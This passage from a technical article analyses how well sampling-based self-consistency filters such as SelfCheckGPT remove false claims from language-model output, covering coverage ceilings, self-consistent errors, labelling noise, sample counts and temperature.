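At best, the filter deletes no true claims. TPR is then 1 and FPR is 0.85, so the filter catches 15% of the false claims. If it deletes just 2% of the true claims, FPR rises to 0.93 and it catches only 7% of the false ones. The maximum share of false claims the filter could catch also falls as false claims become more common, from 30% when 10% of claims are false to 7.5% when 40% are.

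Neither Noh and colleagues nor Cherian and colleagues give the share of claims that were false, but the coverage figures still allow an upper limit on how many of them the filter caught. SelfCheckGPT deleted about 0.8 claims from the average biography. It left at least one false claim in 88% of biographies, so an average of at least 0.88 remained per biography. Even if every deletion was correct and no biography had more than one false claim left, the filter caught 0.8 out of 1.68 false claims, slightly less than half. If errors were independent, about two false claims remained per biography, and the filter caught at most 28%.

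The identity is less informative about filters that delete more claims. If 20% of claims are false, a filter with 70% retention could remove all of them and some true claims as well. The graph version of FactSelfCheck retained 70% of claims on biographies, deleting about eight from each. Yet 63% of the biographies still failed, so many of the deleted claims were true or very many claims were false to begin with.

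Cherian and colleagues say the scores these filters use are only weakly correlated with the truth. They found a weaker correlation for biographies than for medical answers, which fits the lower coverage of biographies in the later test.

### How accurate the responses were before filtering

Deleting claims can't make a passing response fail, so coverage can't have been higher before filtering than after it. Therefore, at most 12% of the biographies and 56% of the medical answers GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote had no claims labelled false before filtering. SelfCheckGPT may have raised coverage only slightly.

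Earlier work suggests that the biographies contained many errors. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of the atomic facts in ChatGPT's biographies of a different sample of people. If the share was similar here, SelfCheckGPT's deletions could have caught at most 7% of the false claims. Claim precision of 58% with coverage near 12% would also mean that errors were very strongly clustered, because almost no biography of this length would pass if errors were independent.

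Mohri and Hashimoto measured unfiltered coverage with labels they made by hand. Of 50 biographies by GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5-Turbo, only about 25% to 30% were free of error. The figure was 75% to 78% for questions people had typed into Google and 75% for maths problems. The samples are small, with a margin of roughly 12 percentage points each way, and they counted as errors any claims they could not verify. Still, the biographies were clearly the hardest of the three tasks.

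### Thresholds, samples and labels

The table of results compares a filter designed to reach 90% coverage with filters that use a threshold of 0.5, which was not chosen to reach any particular coverage. A developer who wanted a stricter filter would raise the threshold. The gap between 12% and 90% therefore reflects the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the scores.

Another experiment by Noh and colleagues helps to separate the two. They replaced the ratings from three models with a frequency score computed from sampled responses and kept the rest of their filter the same. They divided the medical answers into three groups by estimated risk of error, and coverage in each group was still 90% or 91%, against a target of 90%. Retention was between 36% and 49%, only a few points lower than with the original ratings. So sampled responses can support high coverage on medical answers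 if the filter deletes more than half of the claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto had a similar result with GPT-4. They raised the coverage of biographies from about 25% to about 80% by deleting the claims with the lowest frequency scores, which left around half of the claims. Coverage rose by about 15 points on the Google questions when the filter removed a quarter of the claims, and by the same amount on the maths problems when it removed a tenth. A sampling-based filter can thus reach much higher coverage by retaining fewer claims.

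Noh and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT as scoring agreement by measures such as similarity of meaning, contradiction and question answering, but they do not say which one produced their figures. A score that penalizes only contradictions keeps far more claims than one that requires support, so the 97% retention may partly reflect the version they ran.

The samples came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and whether samples from GPT-3.5-Turbo itself would have given higher or lower coverage is unknown. Llama's samples are less likely to repeat a fabrication peculiar to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which should help a check find errors. They may also omit or contradict true claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo would have repeated, which should lower retention. SelfCheckGPT kept 97% of claims, so the loss of true claims can't have been large for that method.

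The labels are a more serious problem. For each medical claim, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether the benchmark's reference answer substantiated it. Some reference answers came from doctors and others from language models. For each biography claim, a program retrieved Wikipedia passages and a language model judged whether they supported it. In both cases, a true claim counts as false if the reference text doesn't mention it.

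The arthritis answer is a likely example. Joint stiffness and fatigue are both recognized symptoms of reactive arthritis, so the reference answer may have left them out. If so, the filter correctly kept both claims, and the answer was counted as a failure even though it contained no error.

Small labelling errors have a large effect on coverage. Suppose each response has 26 claims, all true, and the labeller has a 2% chance of wrongly marking each one false, independently of the others. Measured coverage would be $0.98^{26}$, or 59%, and no filter could do better without deleting claims. With 16 claims per response, the limit would be 72%. Human annotators in Min and colleagues' study disagreed on 4% to 12% of labels, so an error rate of 2% is low for this kind of work.

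Deleting claims reduces the effect, which gives MACI an advantage. It kept about seven claims per biography, and with seven claims the same 2% error rate would limit coverage to 87%. MACI reached a measured 90% because its thresholds were set on labels of the same kind, so they filter out claims that the labeller tends to reject, whether or not those claims are false.

Labelling errors can also raise coverage when the labeller accepts a false claim. These errors may cluster, because Cherian and colleagues showed the labelling model its earlier verdicts on the same biography to keep its answers consistent, so one mistake could lead to others. Clustered mistakes affect fewer responses than the same number of independent ones.

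Bad labels alone could produce the 12% coverage for biographies if the responses contained no errors and the labeller rejected about 8% of true claims. That rate is not impossible, but the explanation is unlikely because about three quarters of the hand-labelled biographies also failed, even though a better model wrote them. For medical answers, a rate of 3.5% would be enough to produce the 56% coverage, and there is no comparable check by hand, so that figure is less certain than the one for biographies. Noh and colleagues also used ExpertQA, a dataset with labels from human experts, but did not report sampling-based checks on it.

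### A test with one claim per answer

If the number of claims is a large part of the problem, a self-consistency filter should do better on questions with a single short answer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used such a filter as a baseline for their own training method. The model answered each trivia question once at temperature 0, then several more times at temperature 1.0. They used a prompt based on SelfCheckGPT to check whether each new answer named the same person, place or thing as the first. If at least half did, the filter returned the first answer; otherwise it returned none.

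The table gives results for six of the eight models tested on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Correct and wrong answers are shown as percentages of all questions, and precision is the share of returned answers that were correct.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Precision, before → after |
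|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1 → 52.7 | 42.8 → 22.5 | 57.1 → 70.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 → 72.8 | 23.1 → 13.7 | 76.9 → 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 → 14.8 | 40.5 → 1.7 | 57.8 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 54.9 | 32.2 → 6.9 | 67.6 → 88.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 → 32.1 | 21.4 → 1.7 | 74.8 → 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 58.4 | 14.8 → 2.1 | 84.4 → 96.6 |

Each answer here is effectively a response with one claim. If an unanswered question counts as covered, as an empty response does, coverage after filtering ranged from 77.5% to 98.3%, much higher than for biographies. The formula predicts this when $m$ is 1, and predicts that the advantage would disappear in longer text. If a response combined ten claims with the precision of Gemma-3-12B's returned answers, and errors were independent, 18% of responses would be free of error. With the precision of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the highest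 in the table, 71% would be.

The same rule affected the models very differently. Gemma-3-12B still answered 87% of the questions it had attempted before filtering, while Qwen2.5-3B answered only 17% and lost nearly three quarters of its correct answers. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge reliably whether two answers agreed, and suggested that a more capable model might have to do the checking. The strictness of a threshold of one half therefore depends on where it is applied. It was lenient for SelfCheckGPT on the biographies but severe for Qwen2.5-3B, whose faulty comparisons probably made consistent answers look inconsistent.

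On harder questions, the filter left many more errors. Altinisik and colleagues tested two Gemma-2 models on HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining several facts; NQ-Open, which uses real search queries; and FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events. With the 9-billion-parameter model, filtering raised precision from 44.2% to 55.9% on HotpotQA, from 53.5% to 62.3% on NQ-Open, and from 50.0% to 54.8% on FreshQA. Nearly half of the FreshQA answers that passed the check were wrong. Each answer had only one claim to get right, so these failures come from wrong answers that the model gave repeatedly, not from the length of the answers.

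### Whether one false claim should count as failure

Coverage of 12% sounds like a description of very bad text, yet if errors were independent the average biography would have had about two false claims out of 26. Critics can reasonably say that a standard which fails such a text is too harsh. Relaxing it changes the result dramatically. With a claim precision of 92% and independent errors, these shares of 26-claim biographies would pass:

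| Standard | Share passing |
|---|---|
| No false claims | 12% |
| At least 90% of claims true | 67% |
| At most three false claims | 86% |
| At least 70% of claims true | over 99% |

Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims in their main experiments on biographies. When they allowed none, their method could seldom guarantee success with a probability above 50% while also keeping most of the text. They argue that a looser standard may suit tasks where errors do little harm or seem unavoidable, such as making holiday suggestions or listing approved drugs that might also work against COVID. For the medical answers, they allowed no false claims.

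Mohri and Hashimoto's finding that a 70% standard brought only small gains is harder to reconcile with the table. If errors were independent, biographies should have needed almost no filtering to meet that standard. The likely explanation is again that errors cluster, and many of the failing biographies probably contained so many false claims that they failed the looser standard too. If that is generally true, a looser standard would raise the share of passing biographies by less than the table suggests.

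A practical argument for the strict standard is that coverage depends much less than the looser standards do on how a program splits text into claims. A response with a mistake in it fails however finely the program splits it, as long as one of the claims captures the mistake. A required percentage of true claims, by contrast, is easier to reach if the program splits off empty statements, such as the arthritis answer's claim that reactive arthritis is a condition. Doing so raises claim precision without telling the reader anything more. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that a percentage has no clear meaning without an agreed way of splitting text. A limit on the number of false claims also depends on the splitting, since one program may count a mistake once and another may count it three times.

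However, coverage depends on length, so it is a poor measure for comparing models that write different amounts. A model that makes six claims with 95% precision has a coverage of 74%, while a model that makes 26 claims with the same precision has a coverage of 26%, even though it produces about four times as many true claims. Comparing coverage at the same number of kept claims would remove much of this bias.

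The strongest part of the objection is that none of these standards distinguishes serious errors from minor ones. A different standard could fail a response only for a major error, such as a wrong dose. Manakul and colleagues' annotators separated major from minor inaccuracies in the passages used to test SelfCheckGPT, but the medical answers and biographies in the later comparison have only true-or-false labels. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how many of the failing responses would have misled a reader about something important.

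## False claims that recur in every sample

A model can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks, as with the oldest-bridge claim in the earlier invented example. Drawing more samples does not solve this, because a recurrence score measures how likely the model is to make a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. As more responses contain such a claim, the highest coverage that any threshold can reach falls.

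### What more samples measure

Each sample is a separate draw from the same model with the same prompt, so each has the same probability of supporting a given claim $c$. Call this probability $\pi(c)$:

$$\pi(c) = \Pr(\text{a sampled response supports } c)$$

By the law of large numbers, the recurrence score $s(c)$ approaches $\pi(c)$ as the number of samples $N$ grows. More samples reduce the random error in the score but don't change $\pi(c)$, which depends only on the model, the prompt and the temperature. If a model makes a false claim with probability 0.98, the claim will score about 0.98 with either 50 samples or 50,000.

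The score is still useful if $\pi(c)$ tends to be high for true claims and low for false ones. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how closely models' confidence matched their accuracy on trivia and maths questions. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text, were close to calibrated when they answered directly. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident.

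Even perfect calibration would not be enough to meet a strict target. A calibrated model is wrong about one in twenty of the claims it makes with probability 0.95, and the score cannot be used to tell which ones. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only 26% of 26-claim biographies would be free of error, as calculated earlier.

### The coverage ceiling

Suppose that a share $b$ of responses contains at least one false claim that every sample supports. That claim has a score of 1, the highest possible, so a filter with any threshold $t$ up to 1 keeps it and the response fails. The other responses, a share of $1-b$, may pass or fail. Therefore

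$$\text{coverage}(t) \le 1 - b \quad \text{for every } t \le 1$$

A threshold above 1 avoids this limit, but only because it deletes every claim. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, no false claim had a perfect score, so $b$ was zero and a threshold of 0.9 gave full coverage. If the false claim in C had scored 1.0 instead of 0.8, no threshold that returned text could have given more than 67% coverage.

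Choosing a different threshold for each prompt doesn't raise the ceiling on coverage, as long as the filter keeps the top-scoring claims. A developer can exceed the ceiling by using other evidence to break ties, or by withholding some responses entirely. If recurrence is the only guide, the developer has to withhold many responses, because the ones that will fail look the same as the others. When responses are withheld at random, the share withheld must be at least $1 - \alpha/b$ to reach a target of $1-\alpha$. With $b$ at 25% and a target of 90%, that is 60% of all responses.

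A low error rate per claim can produce a large $b$ in long text. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being both false and present in every sample, the ceiling for responses with 26 claims is $0.99^{26} \approx 77\%$.

More samples raise the maximum coverage somewhat. A false claim that the model makes with probability 0.9 appears in all of five samples 59% of the time, but in all of 20 samples only 12% of the time. The false claims that remain are those the model makes almost every time. But a true claim with the same probability is just as likely to be missing from at least one sample, so a filter that keeps only claims found in every sample also deletes more true claims as $N$ grows.

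### Self-consistent errors and model size

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call wrong answers of this kind self-consistent errors. In their study, a model answered each question once at temperature 0 and, if that answer was wrong, 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the first answer, and as inconsistent if any differed. Two answers counted as meaning the same if an entailment model judged that each implied the other.

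The low temperature makes the requirement of 15 matches out of 15 easier to meet. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and at temperature 1 the wrong token has a probability of 90% and one alternative has 10%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to 98.8%, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat the error rises from 21% to 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore vary across samples drawn at temperature 1.

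One study tested Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion, on questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If the same holds for claims in longer text, a larger model makes fewer errors but has about the same coverage ceiling, and a recurrence score cannot detect a greater share of its remaining errors.

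Tan and colleagues then tested whether semantic entropy could detect the two kinds of error. This measure groups sampled answers into clusters with the same meaning and calculates how evenly the answers are spread across the clusters. If cluster $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the answers, then

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers that share one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. AUROC here measures how well entropy ranks wrong answers above right ones, with ties counting as half. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

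| Model | SciQ: self-consistent errors | SciQ: inconsistent errors | TriviaQA: self-consistent errors | TriviaQA: inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy detects inconsistent errors well but fails on self-consistent ones, and much of this failure follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because 15 samples agreed, then used semantic entropy to measure disagreement among ten samples at the same temperature. If every self-consistent error had zero entropy and a share $u$ of correct answers had more than zero, AUROC would be $(1-u)/2$, which can't exceed 0.5. An AUROC of 0.46 would then mean that about 8% of correct answers had entropy above zero.

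The results for other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't determine them. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.82 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.76 and 0.63. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states did best, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors are therefore harder to tell from right answers even with measures that don't compare samples. This led Tan and colleagues to add evidence from a second model.

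Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, found a similar pattern on TriviaQA. The best of six consistency scores had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only about 0.65 for the stronger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On PopQA, whose questions cover both famous and obscure subjects, the AUROC was higher for the stronger models, at 0.77 to 0.79 compared with 0.67 for Llama. Whether consistency is less informative for better models therefore depends on the questions.

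### Fifty samples per question

If too few samples were the main problem, high agreement among 50 samples should be a good sign that an answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples collected by 53 people for a graduate course, with 50 samples per question in each run. One of the two question sets was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

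In 77% of its GPQA results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A filter that returned only answers with at least 80% agreement would therefore have had about 63% coverage, counting unanswered questions as covered. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often and was slightly more accurate, at 52% against GPT-4.1's 48%. On 28% of the questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, so those failures were not due to one run or one person's prompt.

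Nobody had recorded the exact model versions used in the course, so Ding repeated the comparison using known versions, with 20 samples for each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent across samples than the mini version's, but both models were right 48% of the time. In a smaller exploratory check on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model was also overconfident.

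These rates may not carry over to ordinary factual text, because GPQA questions are very hard and the multiple-choice format itself creates some agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, part of the apparent confidence proved to come from an option's position rather than its content. A biography has no list of options, so it lacks this source of agreement.

### Response homogenization

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) examines how often a model gives the same answer to a question across samples, whether or not that answer is right. Liu calls this loss of variety response homogenization. The main test drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten responses fell into one cluster.

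On those questions, sampling-based entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, because a single cluster gives zero entropy for right and wrong answers alike and every comparison is a tie. Its AUROC was only 0.572 on the remaining questions, so homogenization only partly explains why it did badly on TruthfulQA. Labelling errors may also have contributed, since a small language model judged the answers and agreed with labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time.

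The 40% figure includes questions that all ten responses answered correctly, so it is not an error rate. For example, when Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten responses correctly said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. This kind of agreement helps a filter. Only questions on which all ten responses are wrong count towards $b$, and Liu does not report their share.

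The size of the effect also depends heavily on how a program decides that two responses mean the same:

| Clustering method | Questions | Share with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pairs of adjacent characters | 790 | 40% |
| Embeddings | 790 | 79% |
| Shared pairs of adjacent characters | first 200 | 28.5% |
| Entailment in both directions | first 200 | 6% to 9% |

The main method compares spelling, and groups two responses together if the pairs of adjacent characters they share make up at least 40% of all the distinct pairs that appear in either one. Two sentences that differ only in a date would easily be grouped together. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, can also be very similar for texts that differ in one important detail. Under entailment, by contrast, two responses with the same answer count as different if each adds its own details.

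Liu calls the 40% figure conservative, but the entailment results make that hard to accept. Liu also reports that the share of questions with one cluster rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, which is puzzling because requiring more shared character pairs should split responses into more clusters. The evidence that homogenization exists is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

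### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues conjecture that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that arise in later training. The first explanation is plausible because a model learns a false statement repeated on many websites in the same way it learns a fact.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, provide indirect support. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several versions, for example with the options or worked examples reordered. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across versions, which fits a benchmark built around popular myths. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, many more answers changed with the prompt, as they would if the models were guessing. But the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides the number of myths, and the study did not alter the training data to see whether the errors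 changed.

Across the 16 models, the score that Ganesh and colleagues based on SelfCheckGPT had significantly different averages for right and wrong answers on Med-HALT ($p = 0.003$) and on a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia ($p = 0.001$), though not quite on TruthfulQA ($p = 0.065$). Their conclusion that hallucination detectors measure consistency and not correctness is therefore somewhat too strong for this score. But the score separated right from wrong answers least well on TruthfulQA, where errors were most persistent.

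A model can also repeat a false guess that appears on no website. Chauhan observed that on PopQA questions about an obscure person's occupation, models sometimes give a common answer such as "politician" every time. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday varied, since no date is an obvious default. Recurrence may therefore be a poor sign that an answer is true for occupations and nationalities, which have likely defaults, and a better one for exact dates.

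A model can also be certain of a false answer when it knows the correct one. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions that the model could answer correctly under other conditions, and found that between 9% and 43% occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some high-certainty errors recur across different settings. Both results suggest that adding missing facts to the training data would not eliminate every self-consistent error, although neither identifies a cause.

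The best experimental evidence concerns training after the base model is finished. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Many then use preference training, which makes responses that people or other models prefer more likely and rejected responses less likely. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common method. Liu compared models from successive stages on 200 TruthfulQA questions, using shared character pairs:

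| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not public | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu-3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

The Qwen3 result clearly shows that post-training can make responses much more alike. Liu attributes the change to DPO, but the evidence for that is thin. In the Zephyr family, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is only from three questions to eight. The average number of clusters per question fell by about as much during supervised fine-tuning (from 9.28 to 8.63) as during DPO (from 8.63 to 8.01). In the Tulu-3 family, it fell during fine-tuning and then rose during the later stages, which included DPO. The stage responsible for the large effect in Qwen3 is unknown because its developers have not released the intermediate model.

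Nakkiran and colleagues give a theoretical reason to suspect that preference training weakens the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Base models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce this loss by moving some probability elsewhere. Training should make such easy improvements, provided that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but DPO uses one that doesn't push confidence to match accuracy.

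Their experiment agrees with the theory. The base Mistral-7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with DPO was much less so. These models belong to the same family as Liu's Zephyr models, so the two studies are not independent evidence about DPO in general. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found worse calibration in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but it measured models' stated confidence, which may not match how often their answers recur.

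Training may also be able to make wrong answers vary across samples instead of recurring. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a calibration reward to the usual reward for correct answers, which is meant to make right answers agree with each other and wrong ones differ. If this works, a recurrence score would be a better indicator of whether a claim is true. Developers who use someone else's model may therefore find that the same check works better or worse on the model's next version.

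### Reasoning models and long responses

Most of these experiments used short answers, and many used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which could expose a mistake or lead every sample to the same mistake. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. These models can answer with or without reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes in the same model.

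Each model answered every question eight times. For a question with $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the particular answer $a$, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers chosen at random are the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Four identical wrong answers give a value of 1, and two different pairs of identical answers give one third. On average, this probability was higher with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of maths and multiple-choice questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. It also rose when Althoubi compared only questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning,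 so the increase was not simply because reasoning left a harder set of questions.

But reasoning also made errors much rarer. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems without reasoning and to 25 with it. Given the probabilities above, two random wrong answers would match on about 44 of the 117 problems and about 13 of the 25. Reasoning therefore made each remaining error harder to detect by sampling but reduced the total number of repeated errors. The smaller total could well raise a filter's coverage ceiling, at least on maths problems.

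Long factual responses are the largest gap in this evidence. Chauhan proposes applying the same analysis to each claim in a long response but leaves the test to future work. On 50 questions, Liu found that the share whose responses formed one cluster fell from 32% to 8% when the response limit rose from 40 tokens to 200. Liu compared whole responses, so this drop does not mean that false claims recur less in longer text. For example, ten biographies can differ in most of their wording and still all contain the same wrong birthplace.

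Earlier filtering results give a rough idea of $b$ in long responses. Mohri and Hashimoto reached about 80% coverage on GPT-4's biographies, and Noh and colleagues reached about 90% on medical answers with a frequency score. If those filters kept all the top-scoring claims and left no response empty, $b$ was at most about 20% for the biographies and 10% for the medical answers. Neither condition is certain, especially because Mohri and Hashimoto also used a confidence rating to break ties.

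If the estimate for medical answers is about right, self-consistent errors explain less than a quarter of SelfCheckGPT's failures on the same dataset, where 44% of filtered answers still contained a false claim. Most of those answers would have failed because the filter kept false claims that did not recur in every sample. A stricter threshold could remove these claims, but it would also remove many true ones. However, a $b$ of 10% would be enough to make a 95% target unattainable.

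## Why coverage varies between runs, topics and groups

Many of the false claims that get past a sampling-based filter recur in only some samples, so which ones the filter removes depends partly on chance. Drawing more samples reduces this variation but does little to reduce variation from the filter's settings or the responses themselves, which is much larger in the published tests.

### Chance in a small set of samples

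Suppose that each sample supports a claim with probability $p$, independently of the other samples. A recurrence score based on $k$ samples then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and five samples, the standard deviation of the score is 0.22. The most likely single score is 0.4, but scores of 0.2 and 0.6 together are more common.

Now suppose that this claim is false, and that the filter keeps any claim that at least half of the samples support. A filter that knew $p$ exactly would always remove the claim. With five samples, the filter keeps it whenever three or more of them happen to support it, which has a probability of

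$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.4^i\, 0.6^{5-i} \approx 0.32$$

A response with three such claims passes only if the filter removes all three. The probability of this is $0.68^3$, or 32%, if the three are independent. The table shows how the result changes with the number of samples.

| Samples | Standard deviation of score | False claim with $p=0.4$ kept | Three such claims all removed | True claim with $p=0.6$ kept |
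|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 52% | 11% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 24% | 43% | 87% |
| 21 | 0.11 | 17% | 56% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% | 92% | 98% |

Adding samples helps slowly, because halving the standard deviation takes four times as many. Going from five samples to 20 raises the chance of a clean response only from 32% to 43%. A 21st sample raises it to 56%, because this filter keeps tied claims and an odd number of samples prevents ties. Small details of the rule can therefore matter as much as a large increase in samples.

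The last column would be the same for a false claim with $p = 0.6$. The filter keeps such a claim 68% of the time with five samples and 87% of the time with 20, so more samples make coverage worse here. With more samples, the filter more reliably keeps claims whose $p$ is above its threshold and removes those whose $p$ is below it, whether or not the claims are true.

The calculation assumes that the three claims are independent, but the filter scores all of them with the same five samples. If the claims always appeared together, the filter would remove all three 68% of the time. Real claims probably fall between these two cases.

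This randomness is serious for one reader, since the same response could pass on one run and fail on the next. It matters much less to a developer measuring coverage over many responses, because each response has its own samples and the errors largely average out. If 500 responses were all like the one above, coverage would be about 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points between runs. For any fixed set of 500 responses, that standard deviation can't exceed 2.2 points.

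### Changing the number of samples

Experiments on the number of samples have mostly measured ranking. Manakul and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT's ranking of passages had a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. The n-gram version needed the most samples before its results levelled off. Bouchard and colleagues checked claims against up to ten full responses. AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.07 between one sample and three, but typically by less than 0.01 beyond five. *LUQ* (2024) scores the sentences of a long text by how well other samples support them. It and *IUQ* also report better results with more samples.

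These small gains suggest that chance isn't the main reason why false claims outrank true ones. If all false claims had $p = 0.4$ and all true ones $p = 0.6$, going from five samples to ten would raise AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81. Bouchard and colleagues saw almost no change over that range, so most of the remaining ranking errors in their data must come from false claims that the model really does repeat more often than some true ones.

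A filter with a fixed threshold needs stable scores as well as a good ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score fell by 0.2, AUROC would stay the same, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete every claim that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) measured ranking and calibration separately, using a Llama model and real search queries. AUROC stayed about level from five to 25 samples, but calibration improved up to about ten. Five samples may therefore be enough to rank answers but too few to give stable scores.

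More samples don't always improve the measured ranking either. Sawczyn and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 20. On the GPT-3 passages, results improved sharply up to five samples and slowly after that. On FavaMultiSamples, detection of hallucinated sentences got worse as samples were added. They explain that methods misclassify normal variation as hallucination when they have few samples, and become more conservative with more. They also warn that AUC-PR can be high for a classifier that gives every sentence the same score.

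That warning applies when software draws straight lines between the points of a precision-recall curve. On FavaMultiSamples, where 21.7% of sentences contain a hallucination, giving every sentence the same score could then produce an AUC-PR of about 61, higher than any real method achieved with 20 samples. Scores from one or two samples contain many ties, which could inflate the area in the same way, so the decline may be partly an artefact of the measure.

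### Temperature

Temperature changes the probability $p$ itself, so more samples can't undo its effect. Suppose that a single token decides an answer. At temperature 1, one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, and six other answers have 10% each. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the wrong answer's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.73$$

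Given enough samples, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes this answer at temperature 1 and keeps it at temperature 0.5. The same would happen to a correct answer with the same probabilities, so a lower temperature can raise retention and lower coverage without making the ranking better or worse.

Sampling temperature has a modest measured effect on ranking. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on trivia questions with a small Llama model and found an AUROC of 0.842 at temperature 0.6, 0.862 at 0.8 and 0.874 at 1.0. *LUQ* found that the correlation between its scores and factuality first strengthened as the temperature rose, then levelled off or weakened. Its explanation is that very uniform samples provide little information, while very diverse ones leave too many sentences without support. A filter would remove those unsupported sentences, so it would retain less and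 lose some true claims.

Raising the temperature also leaves many questions with the same answer in every sample. In Liu's test on common misconceptions, the share of questions whose responses all fell into one cluster dropped from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 40% at 1.0, but only to 38% at 1.5. Taking ten samples instead of three reduced it from 46% to 40%. Neither change helps much when the repeated answers are wrong.

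### The checker and the scale of its scores

Replacing the checker can improve one measure of ranking while leaving another almost unchanged. Sawczyn and colleagues ran the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT with Llama-3.1-70B instead of the original GPT-3.5. AUC-PR barely changed for non-factual sentences but rose from 67.09 to 74.30 for factual ones, and finding factual sentences matters more for a filter. A longer prompt with examples also made little difference to how well the method detected non-factual sentences.

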